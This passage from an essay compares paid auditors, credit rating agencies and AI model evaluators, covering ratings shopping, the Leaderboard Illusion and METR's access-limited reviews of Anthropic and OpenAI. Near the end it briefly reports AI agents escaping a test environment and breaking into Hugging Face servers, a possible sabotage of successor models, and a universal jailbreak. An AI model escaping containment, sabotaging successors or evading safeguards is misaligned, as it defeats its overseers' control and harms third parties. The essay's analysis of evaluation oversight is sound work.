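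Bias can also enter in the write-up. Conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in other studies, so someone who reads only the conclusion of a sponsored study runs a larger risk of being misled.

However, the review compares studies that differ in more than their funding. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed, which would produce some favourable results without any bias. The figure of 1.27 is therefore better read as the difference between two groups of studies than as the effect of sponsorship alone.

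### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, are paid by the companies they audit, but their fees are much larger. Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company in Texas. At a meeting about the account in February 2001, Andersen's accountants discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was also earning money from a partnership involved in the company's off-the-books deals. According to documents described by Fox News (2015), they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. Enron collapsed that December.

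Andersen's accountants clearly knew of both the problem and the fees when they made their choice, though the documents don't prove that the fees decided it. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of a crime connected with its handling of the Enron audit, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then other firms had bought most of the business, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts.

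Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits a public company's auditor from selling it eight types of other service, as Duh and colleagues note in a study of such fees. The act also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not. A committee of the company's outside directors now chooses the auditor, but the company still pays it.

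The ban on other services is based on the idea that these fees make auditors more lenient, and the evidence for this is mixed. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, a review of studies based on company records, found no clear proof that the fees lower the actual quality of audits, but it did find that people trust an audit less when the auditor earns more from other work. The effect on independence in appearance is therefore clearer than the effect on independence in fact. Tax advice seems to be among the less harmful services. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, another review, reports that American studies tend to support the idea that auditors learn useful things about the client from tax work, while results from other countries are mixed.

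These findings fit DeAngelo's formula, in which quality depends on both discovering a problem and reporting it. An auditor who also prepares a company's taxes may be more likely to discover an error but less willing to report it, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Researchers could also miss a real effect because they usually have to judge company audits by indirect signs, such as whether the company later corrected its figures, whereas in Gujarat a second team could retest the same chimney.

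### Unconscious bias

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study judgment and decision-making, think honest auditors are a bigger concern than dishonest ones. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 MIT Sloan Management Review article that Bazerman and Loewenstein wrote with Kimberly Morgan, argues that people whom a company hires, pays and can fire will not judge its accounts impartially, however hard they try. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

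If the theory is right, fear of punishment can't make auditors correct their bias, because they don't know they have it. Stricter rules may not help much either, because a little ambiguity is enough to let bias in. According to Martin's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors can't accurately allow for a conflict that has been disclosed to them, and auditors who disclose one may become more biased. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and to eliminate the conflicts themselves.

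Gujarat only partly fits this theory. Auditors who sold reports for less than the measurements cost were acting deliberately, and they responded quickly when accuracy began to pay. Checks and bonuses can work well against deliberate bias. The drug trials look more like the unconscious bias that Bazerman and Loewenstein describe, because a researcher can sincerely believe that a favourable comparison is the right one. A government that confuses unconscious bias with fraud is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

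### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client's fee. DeAngelo argued in the same 1981 article that a large audit firm has a strong reason to be honest, because other clients would leave if they learned that it had covered for one of them. Investors can also sue the firm.

Andersen is an awkward case for this argument. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) retell a story that its founder refused a client's request, saying he would not do it for all the money in Chicago. Decades later, the firm had one of the most valuable names in accounting and risked it for Enron. The market punished Andersen severely, but only after investors had lost their money. Andersen's fate may have made the remaining firms more careful, but this is hard to test because Sarbanes-Oxley came at the same time.

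Reputation encourages accurate auditing only if the people who choose the auditor want accuracy and eventually find out who provided it. Many factory owners in Gujarat wanted a clean report, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors have better incentives in markets with a few large firms, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. The record of credit rating agencies is also relevant, because a few well-known firms dominate that market.

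Carbon offsets are a more recent example. Companies buy these credits to compensate for their emissions, and the projects that sell the credits choose and pay the auditors who approve them. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles studied 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary carbon credit registry. They found that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of the 95, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that, out of 2,485 projects on the register, Coglianese and Giles picked ones they already knew to be bad.

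The objection has some merit. An auditor that approved 25 projects picked at random from the register would have about a 62% chance of having approved at least one of the 95. The 64% figure therefore doesn't measure how often auditors fail. It does suggest that the failures spread beyond a few firms, as we'd expect if the incentives were at fault. The figure also doesn't show that the other 2,390 projects were sound, since many of them may not have had comparable scrutiny.

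### How AI evaluation compares

Developers choose their evaluators, much as factories did in Gujarat and mayors did in Italy. METR charges developers no fee but still needs them to invite it back. Commercial evaluators such as Accenture also need the fee, so their position is closer to that of auditors under the old Gujarat system. No authority assigns evaluators to developers at random, and no one has yet adopted the proposals to pay evaluators from a common fund.

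Once a model is public, another team can check some evaluations by rerunning them, so an evaluator who invented a score would run a real risk of exposure. Such checks are much harder when the evidence is internal, as it was for METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. An accuracy bonus would be even harder to arrange, because it requires a true answer to compare with the report.

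The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against fixed legal limits, while AI evaluators often choose both the tests and the standard. An evaluator could report honestly that a model failed every hacking task after choosing tasks that were too difficult or giving the model too little time. The drug trials are therefore a better guide than Gujarat to how bias is likely to enter AI evaluations. Bazerman and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity to encourage unconscious bias. A reader should therefore spend more effort checking how the tests were chosen than looking for invented data.

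Penalties are weaker in AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or take away an auditor's certificate, while most AI evaluators have no licence to lose. Concern for their reputation may partly make up for this, because there are few evaluators and other researchers read their reports closely. It should work best for evaluators whose funders want accurate warnings, and less well for firms whose customers would prefer good news. But if the danger is rare, an evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe may keep its reputation for years, because nobody learns of the mistake until something goes wrong.

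## What do credit rating agencies show about raters paid by those they rate?

A credit rating agency publishes a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA for the safest debts to D for those already in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue almost all of these grades. Under the issuer-pays model, the company or bank that issues the debt chooses and pays the agency, and investors see the grade for free. Economists can compare grades with later defaults and with bond prices, so they know much more about how payment affects credit ratings than anyone yet knows about how it affects AI evaluations.

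### How issuers came to pay

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, which worked only if those investors kept the ratings to themselves. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite an observation that agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying was spreading. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974.

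*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to test whether the switch affected ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which a general change in S&P's standards would not explain.

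However, higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after issuers began to pay, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid, possibly because paying issuers hand over private information. In DeAngelo's formula, payment may have made agencies better at discovering a problem but less willing to report it. Both studies found that the switch raised ratings, but they don't agree that it harmed investors.

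Regulators built ratings into their rules. The SEC began officially recognizing certain agencies in 1975. Banks and insurers could hold less capital against highly rated debt, and many funds could buy only "investment grade" debt, meaning BBB or better. A buyer who needs an AAA rating to satisfy a rule may not care much whether the debt deserves it. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by US Senate investigators, found that such requirements put pressure on agencies to inflate ratings. In 2010 Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, admitted that many regulators had assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell, and called that reliance "mistaken", according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*.

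### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the bundle, called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses, so the top tranche could be very safe even if many borrowers defaulted, provided they didn't all default together. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) often repeated the process with tranches of other securities. Few investors could judge such a product themselves, so its sale depended on its rating.

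The agencies gave AAA ratings to huge numbers of top tranches. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that they charged up to $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and up to $750,000 to rate a CDO. Internal emails showed that staff knew some ratings would not hold, and that the agencies delayed tougher criteria to protect their market share. After they updated their models to account for riskier loans, they often did not apply the new models to securities they had already rated.

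In the first two weeks of July 2007, the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On 10 July Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and thousands more downgrades followed. The agencies eventually cut to junk (below investment grade) over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. The Senate investigators called the mass downgrades of July 2007 the most immediate cause of the financial crisis.

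The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It studied Moody's in detail and blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Agencies that honestly misjudged the housing market would also have produced many bad ratings, so we can't infer from the size of the failure how much of it the fees caused.

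Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They had data from a leading agency on 916 CDOs, including the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA under the agency's own model. A 2009 draft of the paper reports that the agency rated more of the CDO AAA than its model supported in 84% of cases, and that the average addition was 12.1% of the CDO. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, that share was 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8%. Where the model's share was already about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

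An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a CDO's experienced manager or extra insurance, but neither explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which we wouldn't expect if the analysts had seen strengths the model missed. If the agency had followed its own model and published default standard, the AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average. This is strong evidence that the analysts' judgment made the ratings less accurate, though it doesn't prove that fees influenced that judgment. Comparing the ratings with the model also leaves out errors in the model itself, which affected every CDO.

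Banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often work out the likely rating before asking for it and adjust a product until it barely passed. An AI developer can do much the same with a public benchmark by training and adjusting a model until it scores well. Even an honest evaluator who then runs the benchmark will report a flattering result.

### Ratings shopping

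Even if every agency is honest, an issuer can mislead investors by getting ratings from several and publishing only the best one. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled a market in which this happens. Each agency gets a private signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and the signal is right more often than not. The agency sets a fee and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it likes the rating, and otherwise the rating is not published. Some investors allow for these incentives, while others take published ratings at face value.

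An agency that gives a good rating despite a bad signal earns a fee now, but may lose future business if the investment fails. In simplified form, it gains from inflating the rating when

$$F > p \times R,$$

where $F$ is the fee, $p$ is the chance that investors catch it, and $R$ is the future income it would then lose. In a boom, few investments fail, so $p$ is low. Trusting investors will also pay more for a product with a good rating, so the agency can charge the issuer a higher fee. A competing agency reduces $R$ because there is less future income to protect, and it gives the issuer a second chance at a favourable rating. Competition can therefore leave investors worse off.

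Shopping for ratings can inflate them even when every rater is honest. Suppose that each rater mistakes a bad product for a good one 20% of the time, and that the raters' mistakes are independent. An issuer that asks four raters then has a 59% chance of getting at least one good rating for a bad product ($1 - 0.8^4$).

Numerical scores behave similarly. Suppose four unbiased raters measure a true score $\mu$, with independent, normally distributed errors that have standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of the four scores is right on average, but the best of them is too high:

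$$E[\text{best of four}] \approx \mu + 1.03\,\sigma.$$

If an AI model's true score on a safety test is 60 out of 100 and $\sigma$ is 5, a developer that publishes the best of four results will report about 65 on average, even if no one lies or makes an unusual mistake. The average inflation is $0.56\sigma$ with two raters, $1.54\sigma$ with ten and $2.00\sigma$ with 27, so a developer gets much of the benefit from the first few raters.

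If the raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation from four raters falls to $1.03\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it compared with independent errors. AI evaluators who use the same benchmarks probably make some of the same errors, so a developer would gain less by shopping among them, and their agreement would give readers less reassurance.

A reader who knew that the published score was the best of four could subtract $1.03\sigma$, so the harm comes from hiding the other three. Bolton and colleagues therefore propose that issuers pay before they see a rating, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce.

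*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated AAA by only one of them. Shopping doesn't fully explain this. If agencies had been honest and issuers had merely picked the most generous, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because both agencies would have had to make the same mistake. The two agencies often disagreed about the underlying assets, yet typically arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. This suggests that agencies raised their own ratings to match their competitors', which economists call catering. An AI developer with two favourable evaluations should likewise get little extra credit for the second if the second evaluator knew the first one's findings and wanted the developer's business.

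### More raters and different customers

Before the crisis, many regulators and politicians expected competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the rise of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how ratings by S&P and Moody's changed in each.

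Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five, or one in nine in a stricter comparison. The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

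Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict. Becker and Milbourn used companies' accounts to predict defaults and found the predictions just as accurate in industries where Fitch was strong, which makes that explanation less likely. Shopping is also an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, the $R$ in the inequality above.

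Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors for its ratings, had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality …*, studied how S&P's ratings of a firm changed after Egan-Jones began to rate it too. Across 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014). S&P seemed to react only when Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. This fits Xia's explanation that S&P feared looking lenient beside a competitor that issuers did not pay.

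Ratings paid for by investors can also be biased. Insurers like highly rated bonds that pay high interest, because the interest earns them more and the rating lets them hold less capital. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes evidence that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, gave more favourable ratings to higher-yielding bonds, especially those that insurers tend to buy. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate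 than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

For AI, these studies suggest that a government gains more from adding an evaluator that developers don't choose than from adding another that they do. Even if the new evaluator is biased or no better than the existing ones, it is useful because its customers or donors want something different, and because the existing evaluators know that someone may publish a less flattering assessment.

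### The Leaderboard Illusion

Something close to ratings shopping came to light in AI in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Developers often quote their rank when they launch a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few large developers test many private variants and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result.

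Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how much chance affects scores. The copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them. The researchers also objected to how the organisers distributed users' votes and prompts, which developers can use to train models that do better on the leaderboard. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined total of about 30%.

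The organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could test variants, and that finding the version users like best is a legitimate reason to test. They also said they published a score only for the model a developer released, and that users kept voting on it after release.

The reply has some force, because the best of 27 different models may really be better than the others. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and voting adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If both are normal, the part of the winner's score that is due to luck averages

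$$2.00 \times \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_T = 10$ and $\sigma_E = 5$, the winning variant would score about 22 points above the average variant. About 18 of those points would be real and 4 or 5 would be luck. If the organisers discarded the old votes and collected new ones after release, the luck would disappear. If the variants were identical, the winner's whole lead of 10 points would be luck.

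The 18 points reflect only that Arena users prefer that variant, perhaps because it is friendlier or writes longer answers. A developer with 27 attempts can find out what they like. The promise to score only released models had also recently failed. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. When the organisers added the public version, it came 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed their rules.

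The organisers of Chatbot Arena continued to allow private testing. Chatbot Arena had begun as a university project, but in May 2025 the company that grew out of it, LMArena, raised $100 million from investors. Later that year it began selling evaluations to AI developers. Like credit rating agencies, LMArena now has customers among those it rates. That is a good reason to want the number of private variants published beside each score, though it doesn't show that LMArena favours its customers.

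### What the reforms achieved

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. If what a bank could buy no longer depended on ratings, issuers would have less reason to seek undeserved ones. The change was incomplete, partly because states regulate insurance. The national association of state insurance regulators still uses ratings, including those of Egan-Jones, to set how much capital insurers need, according to Oxford Law Blogs.

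The act also made it easier to sue the agencies by removing an exemption that had protected them from liability when an issuer quoted their ratings in the official documents for a new security. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required the documents for certain asset-backed securities to include ratings, so new issues of those securities stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement. Regulators had come to rely so heavily on the ratings that the agencies could defeat the reform by withholding them.

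Greater legal risk may also have made agencies too cautious. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, agencies rated corporate bonds lower and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits only for missing dangers would have a similar reason to exaggerate them.

Penalties for past behaviour seem to have changed little. S&P and Moody's both paid large settlements to the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied the simpler market of company loans whose interest rate rises automatically if the borrower's rating falls. For example, a $2.25 billion loan to Disney would have cost the company up to about $225,000 more a year if its rating had dropped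 from A to A−, but nothing extra for a drop from A+ to A.

When a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26% of the average. If fees had no influence, the agencies should have ignored these differences in cost. The pattern held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different times within the life of the same loan, so safer companies choosing such loans can't fully explain it. It was stronger for more profitable clients, remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and did not weaken after the settlements.

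The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the problem. They charged higher interest where a downgrade would be costly, and they were more likely to sell those loans. Later buyers, such as mutual funds, did not demand the same compensation. Readers of AI evaluations may be similarly divided, since researchers who know how an evaluator works can discount its report, while a legislator who sees only the headline probably can't.

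Senator Al Franken's amendment to Dodd-Frank was the most direct attempt to change who chooses the rater. A board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give the first rating to each new mortgage security or similar product. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, but they could not have chosen the agency, much as in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35 in May 2010, but in the final act Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never adopted the plan.

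Critics of assignment argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The board could have addressed the first objection by giving more work to agencies with better records. The Senate investigators similarly recommended that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy. Both ideas require a way to measure accuracy.

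The European Union chose rotation instead. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that issuers in general change agencies periodically, but the final 2013 rules applied this only to re-securitisations, which are products built from other securitised debt. An issuer of these products must normally change agencies after four years, unless it uses at least four. The rules also require two ratings for each securitised product. Rotation limits how long a relationship can last, but the issuer still chooses the next agency, and a second rating adds little if both agencies want the same customer. Because the rotation rule is so narrow, we can learn little from Europe's experience about how rotation would work for ratings in general.

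### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI developers choose their evaluators, as issuers choose rating agencies, and can often decide which results to cite. At present, a lenient verdict mostly brings a developer publicity. It could quickly matter more if governments required a pass from a licensed assessor before a model's release, which the draft American bill of June 2026 might lead to. Some developers would then look for the most lenient assessor. The history of credit ratings suggests that governments should decide who picks the assessor before they make a pass compulsory.

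Whether outsiders can check a rating without permission also matters in both fields. Agencies can rate an ordinary company's bonds from its public accounts, so the company gains little by refusing to cooperate, but CDO issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information. A public AI model is more like the company's bonds, and an unreleased one is more like a CDO. Shopping and selective disclosure should therefore worry a reader most when only invited evaluators can see what a report covers.

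Some AI evaluators, such as METR, charge developers no fee, so the evidence on fees applies best to commercial evaluators. Credit ratings also use one scale, on which AAA is supposed to mean the same thing every year, so researchers could detect inflation when grades rose but defaults did not fall. AI evaluators use different tests for each generation of models, so a gradual loosening of standards could be much harder to spot.

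The largest difference between credit raters and AI evaluators is how often they turn out to be wrong. Becker and Milbourn's sample had about 18,650 yearly records of firms, and about 1% of them were followed by default within three years. That is nearly 190 defaults, enough to compare good ratings with bad ones. Suppose two AI evaluators each approve 100 models. If each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when approved by the careful evaluator and a 2% chance when approved by the careless one, their chances of seeing no catastrophe are 37% and 13%. The careful evaluator is therefore less than three times as likely as the careless one to have a perfect record, and waiting for a catastrophe to learn more would be unacceptable.

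But frequent defaults on ordinary bonds did not stop the agencies from misjudging CDOs, which were new and vulnerable to a nationwide fall in house prices that hardly appeared in recent data. The agencies' good record with companies led investors to trust their ratings of CDOs, which the agencies understood much less well. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if it built a good record on today's models and then applied its methods to more capable models that behave differently.

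Governments could still score AI evaluators on smaller predictions. An evaluator might estimate how likely users are to get past a model's safeguards within a month of release, or what score another team will get when it repeats a test. Such predictions can be checked often enough to show whether an evaluator is regularly too generous or too alarmist. They show less about its judgment of catastrophic risk, so there readers have to rely more on the quality of the reasoning and on who chose the evaluator.

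## Can a developer influence an evaluator it does not pay?

METR takes no payment from AI developers, so they can't punish it by cutting a fee, but they can restrict its access. To examine an unreleased model or a company's internal practices, an evaluator needs records, time with staff and permission to publish, which only the developer can provide. Influence through access is harder to spot than influence through payment, because a restriction that protects a trade secret can also hide a problem.

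### What the developer decides

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a short assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR may well have reached the right answer, but it would have had little chance to notice if Anthropic's scores were wrong, and readers can't tell which words Anthropic changed.

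Even a government evaluator may not get to test what it most needs to. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way to get past the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

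The developer also decides how early an evaluator can start testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model may already be in use inside the company, where it could try to sabotage its successor. Apollo cites an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final model to test. Apollo would gain from a larger role for evaluators, but the example supports its argument.

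An evaluator can refuse to reach a verdict. Apollo Research lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among the models it has examined, but says it declined to give a formal assessment of that model. Refusing protects the evaluator's reputation, but the developer can release the model anyway.

### The value of being invited back

The prospect of future access can influence an evaluator even if the developer never threatens to withdraw it. Suppose an evaluator expects to visit a developer eight more times, and each visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a serious problem that nobody else would find. On average, the visits would uncover 0.8 serious problems. If printing one harsh paragraph raises the chance of being excluded from all eight visits by 20 percentage points, it reduces the expected number of serious problems found by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An evaluator that cares only about safety should soften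 the paragraph unless printing it would do more good than finding those problems.

The developer has leverage here because the evaluator cares about safety. Each decision to soften a paragraph might be sensible, but a government that read twenty softened reports would get a false picture of the industry.

Evaluators also have some leverage over developers, because developers want respected evaluators to examine them and few exist. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive losing one of them. A developer that dropped METR straight after a critical report would also look as if it had something to hide.

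Anthropic has had at least one clear opportunity to punish METR and doesn't appear to have taken it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and said it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One of its objections was that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far deeper access than before. This is good evidence about one company over a few months, but it can't show whether METR left anything out of the May review in order to be invited back.

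### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deeper access led to METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

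*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but was more open than METR expected. METR never tried the unreleased models, but it hadn't asked to, so that gap in the evidence was its own choice.

METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR's overall judgment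 was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

A figure of 1.1 would mean that little had changed, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one. The benchmark data alone can't show which is closer, so METR's judgment also depended on other evidence, much of which readers can't see. AP (2026) left these qualifications out of its one-sentence summary, which said development was happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier and attributed the finding to an "independent monitoring group".

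Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information before publication, and it used that right on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration of AI R&D. This is a serious loss because anyone forecasting the next two years needs to know about those bottlenecks.

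METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Brinsa reports that METR also admitted readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

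The eleven weeks and fifteen interviews made METR more likely to discover a problem but had little bearing on whether it would report one. METR's sole control of its methods and conclusions is real evidence of independence in fact. The redactions make it much harder for anyone else to check whether Anthropic swayed METR's judgment, though they don't suggest that it did.

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of independence, because an evaluator that sees only public information will never have anything redacted. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the developers removed nothing important to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text. METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, so there was more to redact.

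### A disagreement that only access could reveal

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence that it will disagree with its host. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

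Anthropic's public statement was true, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the private figures supported, and an outsider could not have discovered this. Anthropic could have redacted the mildly embarrassing private figure but let METR publish it, which counts in favour of both organizations.

METR's official view was that the models in use in mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra went further, saying in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that she thought Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The two statements are compatible, because METR was judging July's models and Cotra had evidence up to October. Still, when evaluators can also write in their own names, readers can look there for views that an official report expresses more cautiously.

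METR's disagreement is less valuable because METR published its review on 5 November, almost three months after Anthropic's report. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in six months. A developer can therefore lose little by accepting criticism of its past models if the criticism arrives after it has moved on to new ones.

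An evaluator may also fail to examine whether a developer's secrecy is justified. The February risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. METR could judge the report's argument, but said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: approval from the communications team

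METR worked under weaker terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material and not judge its conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

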